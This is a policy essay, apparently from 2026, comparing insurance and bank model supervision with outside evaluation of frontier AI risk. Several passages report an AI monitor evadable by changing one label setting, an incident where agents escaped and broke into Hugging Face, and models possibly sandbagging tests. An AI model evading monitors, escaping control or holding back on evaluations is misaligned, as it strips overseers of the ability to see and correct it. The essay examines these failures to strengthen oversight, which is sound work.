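Blending works best when the models make different mistakes, because some estimates will be too high and others too low. It cannot correct a mistake they all make. If the true 1-in-100-year loss in the example were $25 billion, no weighted average of models A and B would reach it.

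Adding models reduces error less when their errors have a common source. Suppose seven models each have a typical error of 30 per cent. If the errors are unrelated, the error of the average is about 11 per cent (30 divided by the square root of seven). If half of the variance in the errors comes from a common source, the error of the average is about 23 per cent, and adding more such models could never bring it below 21 per cent. The shared error would not show up in the spread among the models, because it moves every estimate in the same direction.

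Florida's models may share errors because they use the same storm record and their developers read much of the same research. The review process may add another shared error. When the Commission required RMS to use the average hurricane frequency since 1900, it made the accepted models easier to compare, but if hurricanes had become more frequent, it also pushed their estimates towards the same error. The spread among the models in Heitfield's data narrowed slightly between 2019 and 2021, after some firms made major updates. The models may have become more accurate, but they could also have converged without becoming more accurate.

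### Cyber models and their shorter history

Cyber catastrophe models simulate events such as a long outage at a large cloud provider, or malware that spreads through thousands of insured companies. They are much newer than hurricane models and draw on data from far fewer large losses. Past losses are also a weaker guide to future ones, because attackers change their methods and companies replace their software.

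Published estimates of the 1-in-200-year loss for the world's cyber insurers have differed by roughly a factor of two. That is not obviously worse than the spread for an average Florida ZIP code, though one figure is for a rare global loss and the other for an average local one. This comparison doesn't show that cyber models are about as good as hurricane models, because hurricane modellers have had many storms to reveal their errors, while cyber modellers may agree partly because they have imagined the same few scenarios. Agreement between models in a young field is therefore weak evidence that they are accurate, though a wide spread still shows that at least some of them are wrong.

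### A common input for AI risk estimates

AI risk is closer to cyber risk than to hurricane risk in this respect, but governments could still use forms like Florida's to separate differences between AI models from differences between developers' assessment methods. The invented figures below show the yearly chance that each model contributes to a specified catastrophe, as estimated by its own developer's risk team and by the other developer's team.

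| | Developer 1's model | Developer 2's model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Estimate by developer 1's team | 10 in 10,000 | 8 in 10,000 |
| Estimate by developer 2's team | 2.5 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |

If each team assessed only its own model, the government would see 10 and 2, and might conclude that the first model was five times as dangerous. In the full table, the first model is only 1.25 times as dangerous by either team's method. The remaining factor of four comes from the difference between the methods. With only the original two reports, the government might have put its strictest controls on the more cautious developer.

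Developers may not want to give rivals this kind of access, so it might be easier to share the evidence than the models. A government could write one file describing a hypothetical AI system, its test scores, its safeguards, who can use it and the country's defences. Several teams would then estimate the chance and size of a specified harm and submit their answers on the same form. The file would contain no company's secrets, so the government could publish it along with the answers. Joint testing of real models is a related idea, but it compares scores, not estimates of harm.

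The exercise would be most useful if teams also reported intermediate steps on the form, such as the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards and the chance that the attack then succeeds. Two teams could give the same final probability for opposite reasons, or differ tenfold because of a single step. These intermediate estimates would show the government which step to study first. The Commission has a similar principle of concentrating on the parts of a model that cause the most variation in results.

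A common file would not show which team was right. Florida can at least compare its models with insurance claims after each hurricane. AI teams that agreed closely might all have overlooked the same route to disaster, and this could be more likely if the file described only the routes its writers had thought of. As a precaution, each team could add its own scenarios, with those results reported separately so that answers to the original file remained comparable.

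## Approval of insurers' own capital models

Florida's review covers models that specialist firms sell. In Europe, an insurer can build its own model and ask its supervisor for permission to use it to calculate required capital. This is closer to AI developers' position, because the company that produces the risk estimate also gains if the estimate is low.

An insurer's capital is what it owns beyond what it expects to owe. Solvency II, the EU's rules for insurers since 2016, requires enough capital to cover the coming year's losses with 99.5 per cent probability. An insurer with its own model might simulate the next year 10,000 times and rank the results by loss. The worst 0.5 per cent is fifty results, so if the fiftieth-worst loss is €400 million, the insurer needs about €400 million of capital. An insurer that held exactly the required amount every year would still have about a 5 per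 cent chance of falling short at least once in ten years.

Most insurers instead use a standard formula, which applies the same fixed charges to everyone. The formula suits an average company but can be badly wrong for one that mainly insures satellites, for example. Supervisors also hope that insurers who model their own risks will manage them better. But permission to use its own model can also save an insurer money. If the formula requires €500 million of capital and the insurer's model requires €400 million, the insurer needs €100 million less. At a cost of capital of 8 per cent, that saves €8 million a year.

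The insurer therefore has to prove its case, and it must keep using the standard formula until the supervisor agrees. AI developers usually start from the opposite position. A forum post, *why ai evaluation regimes are bad*, objects that evaluators let companies carry on until someone shows that a particular system is dangerous, which puts the burden of proof on the public. Insurance supervisors can put the burden on the company because any firm without an approved model must use the standard formula, and AI regulators have no equivalent default.

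### The approval tests and their AI equivalents

Under the *use test*, an insurer must show that its managers rely on the model in ordinary decisions, such as how much reinsurance to buy. Good evidence would include records of decisions that the model's results changed. Managers are less likely to tolerate a model that understates risk if they also risk the company's money on it. An AI developer could similarly show that its test results had delayed a release or restricted what its own staff could do with a model. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety after a series of incidents. This shows that safety concerns can affect expensive decisions, but these decisions followed failures. To meet a use test, a developer would need to show decisions that followed a warning.

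The *statistical quality* test covers data and methods. The insurer must justify its assumptions, update its data at least once a year, and show that the data are accurate, complete and appropriate. Solvency II doesn't prescribe a method, but the model must rank the company's risks well enough to guide decisions. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a check on whether the evidence in a risk report supports its conclusion. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, checked Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in this way and found that the section on AI automating the company's research did not adequately support its conclusion.

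According to METR's updated review, Anthropic had based its judgement of the model's abilities mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even a unanimous answer from 16 people leaves a lot of doubt. If 17 per cent of all staff disagreed, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about one time in twenty.

For *calibration*, the insurer must show that its capital figure corresponds to the 99.5 per cent target. It can use a different measure or time period if policyholders get equal protection. The supervisor can also make the insurer run its model on a benchmark portfolio with outside data, much as Florida makes every firm model the same houses.

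AI thresholds are harder to calibrate because most of them aren't numerical, and even numerical ones are difficult. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the report, in which the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. "Less than two" may have been correct, but "about two" would have given readers a better idea of how close the estimate was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

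*Profit and loss attribution* requires the insurer to explain, at least once a year, where its actual profits and losses came from. Suppose it lost €60 million, and the model's categories account for €45 million from storms and €5 million from falling bond prices. The insurer must then look for the source of the remaining €10 million loss. That source may be a risk the model omits.

An AI developer could do the same with incidents. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI could have checked whether its risk assessment had included each step, from the escape to the attack on an outside company. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes a related analysis of developers' internal incidents, which would also examine whether training may be hiding evidence of worse behaviour. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating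 the Hugging Face incident. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in the GovAI paper *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the investigators could not query the model involved. The investigators also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

*Validation* is a regular check by people who did not build the model. They compare its results with experience, vary its inputs and look for events that could bankrupt the insurer. But experience provides little evidence about very rare losses. If the model is right and the yearly chance of a loss beyond its limit is 0.5 per cent, the insurer has a 95 per cent chance of seeing no such loss in ten years. If the yearly chance is actually 2 per cent, the chance of seeing none is still 82 per cent. Validators therefore have to spend much of their time on the model's parts and assumptions.

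The Frontier Model Forum describes three similar checks for AI: rerunning a developer's tests, reviewing whether they measure what they should, and examining the argument from the results to a safety conclusion. Rerunning a test requires a nearly identical model and a full record of the original procedure, which outsiders often can't get.

The *documentation* test requires an insurer to give a written account of its model's theory, assumptions and data, including the circumstances in which the model does not work well. STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, is the closest AI equivalent. An equally strict AI rule would require the developer to state when its safety judgement would fail, for example if attackers could retrain the AI model or combine it with a rival's.

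Finally, an insurer remains responsible for any *external models and data* it buys. It has to explain why a vendor's model suits its business and which settings it chose, so Florida's acceptance of the model would not be enough. AI developers also use tests made by others. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 model reports and finds that 68 per cent were internal. There were few outside evaluators, and the same ones worked for several developers, some of which helped fund them. A developer that relies on an outside test should be able to explain where the test fails.

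A 2025 EU directive, which applies from 30 January 2027, requires insurers with their own models to regularly give supervisors an estimate of the capital they would need under the standard formula. UK reforms that took effect at the end of 2024 removed some of the detailed requirements. They also made it easier for the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the UK's insurance supervisor, to approve a model with known limitations if the PRA requires extra capital or other safeguards. An AI regulator might find the UK approach useful, since no current method of assessing AI risk would pass all the tests, but temporary allowances could become permanent.

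### Changes, drift and add-ons

An insurer needs the supervisor's consent before it makes a major change to an approved model. It can make minor changes under a policy agreed in advance, but it must watch for minor changes that together amount to a major one. AI developers alter prompts, filters and tools so often that the rule on combined minor changes might matter more to them than the rule on major changes.

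Supervisors also watch for model drift, a gradual fall in the capital requirement without a matching fall in risk. If each yearly update lowers the requirement by 3 per cent, it falls by 14 per cent in five years, though no single update looks alarming. Drift can happen even when insurers are honest. They have more reason to look for errors that raise their requirement than for errors that lower it, so they will probably correct more of the errors that raise it. The PRA has looked for drift by comparing the modelled requirement with the standard formula and with simple measures of an insurer's size.

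A regulator could detect drift in AI by keeping a few old tests and running them on every new model with the same settings. If scores rose sharply while a developer's stated risk stayed the same, the developer would have to explain why. Better safeguards could be a good explanation, but a new definition of the threshold would not.

Comparing insurers' models can reveal one that was too optimistic from the start. Each year, the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, has insurers with their own models estimate the risk of the same made-up investment portfolios. An unusually low estimate gives the national supervisor a reason to ask questions, though it may still be right.

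If a model has a serious gap, the supervisor can impose a capital add-on. For example, it might add €40 million to a modelled requirement of €400 million because the model ignores some effects of inflation. The insurer can keep using a model that is mostly sound, but it must hold the extra capital. The supervisor reviews the add-on at least once a year and removes it when the insurer has fixed the problem. Similarly, an AI regulator could make a developer apply the safeguards for the next threshold up until it had answered a specific criticism. This penalty would be cruder, because safeguards come in large steps while capital can rise by any amount.

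### How incentives affected banks' risk estimates

Banks also use their own models to set required capital, with supervisors' approval. Researchers could check those models because several banks often lend to the same company, and because many loans default. Their results suggest that approval does not stop banks from underestimating risk when doing so benefits them.

Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, studied large US loans that groups of banks had made jointly. Each bank in a group estimated the probability that the same borrower would default, so lower estimates could not be explained by safer customers. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates, especially for large, risky or opaque loans. A 2014 version of the paper put the difference across a portfolio at up to one percentage point, which could raise the typical loan portfolio's capital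 ratio by as much as a third, for example from 9 to 12 per cent. The low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in the loans' interest rates, which suggests they were less informative as well as too low.

In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng studied trading losses at large banks in the US, Canada and Europe. Each bank reports a daily loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, or about 0.6 days a quarter. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation relative to its assets, its losses exceeded the reported figure on about 1.3 more days in the next quarter, an increase of roughly twice the sample average. The underreporting was worse when the financial system was under stress, which is when supervisors most need accurate figures. Regulators penalise banks whose losses exceed the reported figure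 too often, but the penalty comes later, and a bank short of capital may care more about the current quarter.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) uses the fact that German banks moved their loans to the model-based system in stages to compare loans under the new system with similar loans still under the old one. It found that banks systematically underreported risk, more so when they had more to gain. In a 2016 version of the paper, actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the models predicted. Loans made under the models had lower capital charges but defaulted more often. They also carried higher interest rates, so the banks seem to have known the loans were riskier than their official estimates implied.

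These studies don't cover AI developers, which also have reasons to look capable or cautious. But they suggest that a regulator should look hardest at a company that is about to release a model and would face large costs if the model crossed a threshold. They also suggest comparing a developer's official risk estimate with decisions that put its own money at stake. If a company tells the government that a model poses little cyber risk but won't give the model access to its own servers, the refusal may be more informative than the estimate.

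In 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, tested banks' models by having 32 large banks estimate the risk of the same set of borrowers. The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky they were. These differences could move a 10 per cent capital ratio by up to two percentage points in either direction, though most banks were within one point. AI developers might likewise agree on how to rank hazards long before they agree on how likely each one is.

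The Committee later adopted an output floor. Once it is fully in force, a bank cannot use its own models to reduce its total risk-weighted assets, the figure used to set its required capital, below 72.5 per cent of the standard method's figure. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. The floor limits how much a bank can gain from an optimistic model. But it also raises required capital for a bank whose loans are as safe as its models estimate, and may encourage that bank to make riskier loans because they no longer require extra capital. Solvency II has no such floor for insurers' models.

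An AI floor could be a minimum set of safeguards for every model that scores above a threshold on a government test, whatever the developer concluded about the model's risk. The test would need to measure danger only roughly. The floor would sometimes impose safeguards on a harmless model, and a developer might train its model to score just below the threshold.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

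AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators work in their offices, with access similar to that of employees. Charnock and colleagues describe the first such assessment, in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An agent could avoid the monitor by changing a single setting that altered the label. METR thought outsiders without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems would have been very unlikely to find this flaw.

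In a longer assessment from 12 August to 29 October, METR estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models, using interviews with about fifteen staff and internal data on tests, computing power and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. The evaluators concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main benchmark gave 1.9 times, and other reasonable analyses of it gave between 1.1 and 2.9. An insurance validator would want this sort of sensitivity analysis.

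Outsiders can't check the conclusion, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is plausible for details of how it trains models. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to list in general terms what it had seen. But before METR had reached any conclusion about how Anthropic divides computing power between safety and other work, Anthropic dropped the planned check, and a right to publish is worth less if the company can decide what the evaluator examines.

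Anthropic expanded the arrangement in October, and six METR employees now have workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto the conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares these arrangements with insurance supervision and with what Charnock and colleagues recommend.

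| | Independence | Right to publish | Redaction | Power to compel correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance supervisor | Public authority | Keeps most findings on models confidential | Not needed for confidential findings | Can refuse or withdraw approval, or add capital |
| METR at Anthropic | Funded by donations, but Anthropic controls its access | Yes, with no company veto | Anthropic can redact; METR can disclose this | None |
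| OpenAI's four assessors | Separate organisations with an agreed scope | Yes, but OpenAI can ask for a delay | OpenAI can redact confidential information | None; the agreements are voluntary |
| GovAI paper's proposal | Protected by terms agreed in advance | Detailed public report at least quarterly | Narrow right, with a note on whether it affects the conclusions | Escalation to the board, and to government as a last resort |

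AI evaluators can publish a good deal about what they find, but unlike the insurance supervisor, they can't force a correction. The supervisor publishes little about individual models. A national risk picture would need some power to force corrections and some published findings. Charnock and colleagues want the evaluator to keep editorial control, so that a company can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. They also want the company to name a senior employee to answer for its response and to publish a plan for acting on the recommendations.

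The paper sets out seven design questions: what the evaluators examine, how they gather evidence, how long they stay, when they come, on what terms, what they publish and who hears about serious problems. Timing may matter as much as access. A developer that decides when evaluators visit can pick a quiet month, but permanent evaluators would see how its practices change before a rushed release. The paper recommends continuous assessment, with separate investigations after serious incidents.

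Independence is harder to settle by contract. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes it a condition that evaluators own no shares in the company they evaluate. METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but developers give it access and free use of their models. During the autumn assessment, one METR team member had been discussing a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. US banking law goes further and bars certain senior examiners from taking paid work with a bank for a year after they supervised it.

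METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that disclosing this isn't enough, and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

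### Levels of access

Most outside evaluators still work from their own offices, with much less access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels, AL1 to AL3. At AL1, evaluators can send the model questions and read its answers, but they learn little about how the developer built or tested it. At AL2, they also see some of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and receive substantial information about it. At AL3, they can inspect the model fully and retrain it, and the developer gives them comprehensive information.

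The authors suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for large improvements, and AL3 for exceptional jumps in ability or cases where the release depends on the result. They match the levels to three standards in the EU's Code of Practice, which requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define it precisely. Time is also a constraint. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

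Deeper access makes an evaluator less likely to miss a dangerous ability, because the evaluator can retrain a model that refuses or look for signs that it is holding back. But an evaluator who can retrain a model could also produce a dangerous version or reveal how to get round the safeguards. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, worked with 39 experts on a matrix that sets types of access against such risks. It would be useful for a national record to label every outside result with its access level, because "no dangerous ability found" at AL1 is much weaker evidence than the same finding at AL3, especially after only four days of testing.

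### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examines 449 outside evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. Companies gave no specific and proportionate public response to 154 (86 per cent) of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of a wider set of 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

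These figures probably understate how often companies act. The study counts a response only if the company publicly describes a specific change and credits the finding, so it misses undisclosed fixes. A company may have good security reasons not to disclose a fix. But a government that relies on public evidence can't tell an undisclosed fix from an ignored warning, so it would have to treat both as unresolved. An insurance supervisor avoids this problem because it can demand proof that a problem was fixed.

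Voluntary arrangements can also leave out the most useful findings. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that a company could withdraw without a public announcement. METR also left out some unflattering claims and avoided comparing the companies. Those concessions may have been necessary to get four rivals to take part, but they removed the comparison that a peer review of insurers would start with.

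### False authority and the alternative to approval

Approval can make a weak estimate look official. The German banks that underreported risk used models their supervisors had approved. Gyges worries about something similar at Anthropic, where METR's presence might persuade people that someone has the company under control. Approval can also make models more alike. If supervisors compare each model with accepted practice, a company has a reason to copy models that have already passed. A common set of approved AI tests would make results easier to combine, but every developer might prepare for the same tests and overlook the same danger.

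Without outside review, though, the developer's own estimate remains the main evidence, and customers and ministers may trust it anyway. METR found a gap in Anthropic's monitoring and a badly supported argument in its risk report. After the second finding, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and updated its own review accordingly. The bank studies also partly support this reply. Because supervisors had made banks report their estimates in a standard form, researchers could show that approved models were biased.

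Outside review therefore seems clearly better than self-assessment alone, but formal approval is harder to defend for AI at present. Insurance supervisors approve a model against a stated target of 99.5 per cent, but AI has no agreed target. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that developers' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that outsiders should focus on producing and publishing evidence. If evaluators explain how they reached their conclusions, other scientists can also judge whether the evaluators are any good.

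An AI regulator could publish a review statement without calling it an approval. The statement would give the reviewers' level of access, the time they were allowed, the evidence that the company withheld and any criticisms the company had not answered. Developers could keep their own tests alongside the common ones, so that the tests didn't all share the same blind spots. The regulator could also set minimum safeguards that a good review could not reduce, so developers would gain less from a friendly evaluator.

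## Common disaster scenarios set by a supervisor

A supervisor who doesn't trust firms' own probabilities can set a common scenario instead of asking for them. The supervisor describes one disaster in detail and tells every firm to assume it has happened. Each firm estimates its loss on what it actually insures, and the supervisor adds up the answers and questions any that look odd. Florida's review, by contrast, gives every modeller the same houses and lets each decide which storms to expect.

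Suppose the event is a five-day outage at a large cloud provider. One insurer may expect this once in 50 years and another once in 500, but neither has to report its estimate, and the difference doesn't affect the total. They can still disagree about the consequences, such as how many customers depend on the provider and how quickly they would recover. The figures below are invented.

| Insurer | Cover sold to users of the provider ($m) | Estimated loss ($m) | Loss as a share of cover |
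|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |
| B | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |
| C | 3,000 | 30 | 1% |
| Total | 6,000 | 190 | 3% |

Insurer C's unusually low estimate may have a good reason, such as policies that pay nothing for the first four days of an outage. But C may simply have assumed that its customers could switch to another provider within a day. If the supervisor rejects that assumption and applies A's 5 per cent, C's loss rises to $150 million and the total to $310 million.

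### Lloyd's Realistic Disaster Scenarios

Lloyd's of London is a market in which many separate syndicates sell insurance, backed by a shared central fund. Its managers therefore need to know whether too many syndicates have insured against the same disaster. For decades they have set Realistic Disaster Scenarios, such as a hurricane in Florida or an earthquake in California. Each syndicate reports its loss before and after reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy). Lloyd's uses these figures to check individual syndicates and the market as a whole. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) report that 57 underwriting firms took part in 2023, and list climate, terrorism and cyber among the subjects.

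Both figures matter because the loss after reinsurance doesn't show how much a syndicate relies on other companies to pay. A syndicate that expects to lose $200 million before reinsurance and $20 million after it is relying on them for 90 per cent of the cost. Lloyd's can also insist on an answer, because it decides which syndicates may trade in its market. Few governments have that kind of power over AI developers.

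### The UK's stress tests

The PRA, the UK's insurance supervisor, also sets common scenarios. The Bank of England, which includes the PRA, describes them as "severe but plausible". A test before Solvency II took effect covered 63 per cent of the general insurance market, which excludes life insurance. Insurance Age's *GI firms pass stress test* reports that the insurers coped overall and that an economic scenario did the most damage, mainly because corporate bonds lost value. The PRA later included a climate exercise in a test and graded the industry's performance on that test "B+, a fair effort", according to Insurance Insider's *Climate change, secondary perils among problem children in PRA stress test*.

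In May 2026 the PRA tried a live version, the Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test. It ran for three weeks and included a market downturn, a ransomware attack on manufacturers, earthquakes, hurricanes and a UK windstorm. KPMG (2026) describes how insurers had to respond to each event as it developed, without the market data and trade-body messages they would have had in a real crisis. The 25 participants, including the Lloyd's market, represented more than 80 per cent of the sector.

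The PRA published the results on 23 November. No insurer fell below its required capital, according to Business Quarter's *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies* (2026). The market downturn again did the most damage to insurers' capital, which fell from 183 to 158 per cent of the requirement. Reinsurance absorbed about 72 per cent of the losses from the insured events. Even so, most participants would have exceeded their own risk limits without emergency measures.

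The cyber results matter most for AI. Insurers used considerably different methods to assess the ransomware attack and relied heavily on professional judgement. Several had trouble finding out which technology and suppliers their customers depended on. Losses from the attack were fairly modest before reinsurance, but after reinsurance they were within the range for the natural disasters. Reinsurance must therefore have covered a smaller share of the cyber losses than of the losses from at least some of the natural disasters. For example, a £100 million storm loss with 80 per cent reinsurance and a £40 million cyber loss with 50 per cent reinsurance would both leave the insurer to pay £20 million.

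Some of this variation may come from differences between insurers' customers rather than their methods. The PRA could separate the two, as Florida does with its standard houses, by asking every insurer to estimate the claim from the same made-up manufacturer.

The PRA designed the exercise mainly to test crisis management, and it did not pass or fail individual companies. It plans to use the findings to examine insurers' dependence on reinsurance, their loss estimates and whether their recovery plans would work. *UK Insurers Urge Bank of England to Rethink 'Dynamic' Stress Test* (Seers and Tinson, 2026) reports that the insurance industry had already asked the PRA to rethink the live format, partly because of heavy reporting demands. The PRA has no plans for another general insurance test before 2029. An AI exercise would have to be repeated sooner, because developers would release several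 generations of models in that time.

### The US Treasury's terrorism scenario

The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, and many then stopped covering terrorism. In 2002 Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to commercial customers and shares extreme losses with the insurers. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums in the relevant types of insurance. The government pays 80 per cent of the losses above that, provided the industry's total losses exceed $200 million. An insurer with $1 billion of these premiums and $500 million of losses would pay $260 million, and the government would pay $240 million.

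Since 2017, the Treasury has included a scenario in its yearly data call, a compulsory request for data, to see how the programme would work in practice. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and explode it over data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, and at about the same time use malware to attack a large cloud provider. The Treasury gave insurers the exact location, the types of building, and the numbers of dead and injured, and told them to assume that cloud service would return within 168 hours.

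The Treasury's Federal Insurance Office published the results in its *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). In the table, "captives" are insurers owned by the companies they insure.

| Type of insurer | Share of premiums | Property and worker injury losses ($bn) | Cyber losses ($bn) | All losses ($bn) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Larger US insurers | 78% | 0.7 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
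| Foreign insurers outside US groups | 6% | 0.8 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Captives | 5% | 0.04 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Small US insurers | 11% | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |
| Total | 100% | 1.6 | 12.9 | 14.6 |

The explosion accounts for about a tenth of the insured loss, and the cloud attack for the rest. Foreign insurers and captives collect 11 per cent of the premiums but would bear 71 per cent of the losses before federal help and reinsurance. An official who had divided the total loss by market share would therefore have misjudged which companies were most exposed. The separate property and cyber figures add up to about $90 million less than the combined total, and nearly all of that gap comes from the foreign insurers. The gap is too small to matter here, but it shows that answers can be inconsistent even within one form.

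Of the $14.6 billion, insurers would pay about $5.6 billion, private reinsurers $4.1 billion and the government $4.8 billion. The government would then have to recover 140 per cent of its share, or about $6.8 billion, through surcharges on commercial insurance policies, including those of businesses that had bought no terrorism cover.

Participation in the US Treasury's *2026 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Data Call* (2026) is mandatory, and the deadline was 15 May with no extensions. Small insurers with less than $10 million of relevant premiums are exempt. Measured by premiums, the response rate was at least 99.7 per cent for larger US insurers and at least 74.1 per cent for small ones. The Treasury estimates that 85 to 95 per cent of foreign insurers responded. Small insurers don't answer the scenario question, so their lower response rate affects only other parts of the data call.

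A private data company collects the answers and passes them to the Treasury in aggregated or anonymous form. This protects business secrets but makes it harder for officials to question an outlier. The Treasury also compares the premiums that insurers report with their filings to state regulators. The comparison in the Treasury's report shows only whether insurers have reported their volume of business correctly, although Carpenter and colleagues describe it as a check on the catastrophe estimates. An insurer's premiums could match its filings even if it badly underestimated the damage from a cloud outage.

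The scenario question also leaves out liability claims, such as lawsuits against a company for poor security, because the Treasury considers them too hard to forecast. Liability claims made up an estimated 12 per cent of losses from the September 11 attacks. The share could be larger in an AI disaster, since victims might sue the developer, the company that used the model and the company whose systems failed.

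The Treasury uses the results to estimate when the programme would pay and which insurers would need it, and reports to Congress every two years. It uses other parts of the data call to build artificial portfolios that resemble those of about 60 cyber insurers, and runs one commercial cyber model on all of them. This removes the differences between insurers' methods, but makes the Treasury dependent on one model. The whole programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year, according to Carpenter and colleagues. That doesn't include the time insurers spend on their answers.

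### A proposal for AI, and three objections

In April 2026 the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in leading banks to discuss the threat from Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In August, Carpenter and colleagues proposed that the government adapt the terrorism data call to catastrophic AI risk. Officials would describe an AI disaster, and insurers would have to estimate the damage. The description alone could help officials by showing where defences were weak. The insurers' responses would provide systematic estimates of the total loss, which existing AI war games don't produce. These games include exercises run by RAND, a research organisation, in which people lose control of an AI system. Repeating the data call every year would also give insurers and officials practice.

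Carpenter and colleagues argue that insurers could cover AI risks even though they have no loss history to work from. Terrorism looked just as uninsurable in the autumn of 2001, they note, yet a market for terrorism insurance now exists across the United States. They add that an AI-assisted attack could cause kinds of damage that insurers already study. For example, a hospital whose computers stop working loses much the same amount whether a person or an AI system wrote the malware.

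This second reply is stronger. The terrorism market recovered with the government covering most of the extreme losses, so its recovery doesn't show that insurers learned to estimate them well. Mitchell and Silke (2023), in *Assessing the Nature and Role of Terrorism Risk Models*, note that very little research has looked at how insurers calculate terrorism risk. With a common scenario, insurers don't have to estimate how often the event happens, which is the question for which loss history matters most. But the insurers in the British exercise struggled to assess even the consequences of an ordinary ransomware attack. They would probably do worse with something with no close precedent, such as AI agents that keep copying themselves to new computers for months.

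The harm might also spread beyond the event that officials described. Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI disaster could be global and that one failure could set off others. They answer that estimates for one event would still help with similar ones, and that any policy for frontier AI will have to work on a larger scale. That is true but doesn't solve the problem, because the Treasury's scenario assumes that the cloud returns within a week and so doesn't estimate the damage in the third week. Some scenarios already exceed what the programme would pay for. One modelled attack on nuclear power plants caused losses of more than $240 billion, but the programme's limit is $100 billion a year.

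Two British practices would help. In a live exercise, the supervisor can add a second failure after firms have responded to the first. The PRA also expects insurers to carry out reverse stress tests, in which a firm assumes it has collapsed and works backwards to possible causes. A government could ask a power company how long a cloud outage would have to last before the company could no longer run the grid safely. If the answer was nine days, a seven-day scenario would miss the most important part. Neither practice would reveal a chain of failures that nobody had imagined.

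The third objection is that insurers know little about AI models, but they may not need to for this exercise, because the scenario can state what the AI system did and leave insurers to estimate the claims. The officials who write the scenario would then need to know what current models can do, and developers and government testers have most of that knowledge. Insurers would also need better information about their customers' technology than they had in the British exercise. An AI data call should therefore also question organisations other than insurers.

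Carpenter and colleagues also expect the exercise to calm exaggerated fears, because underwriters would give less weight to the least plausible disasters. But the Treasury asks what an event would cost, not whether it could happen, so a careful insurer could calculate the damage from an impossible attack. A separate panel of technical experts would have to judge whether each step of the scenario was plausible before insurers saw it.

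### One scenario and who would answer it

A government could begin with a cyberattack scenario, since insurers and hospitals already plan for cyberattacks. Suppose criminals use stolen customer accounts at several AI developers to run agents. The agents find a previously unknown flaw in widely used remote-access software and, within 48 hours, disable the computers of 60 hospitals and 20 water companies in one region. On the fourth day, the criminals switch to an AI model that anyone can download, so the developers can no longer cut them off.

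| Who answers | Questions |
|---|---|
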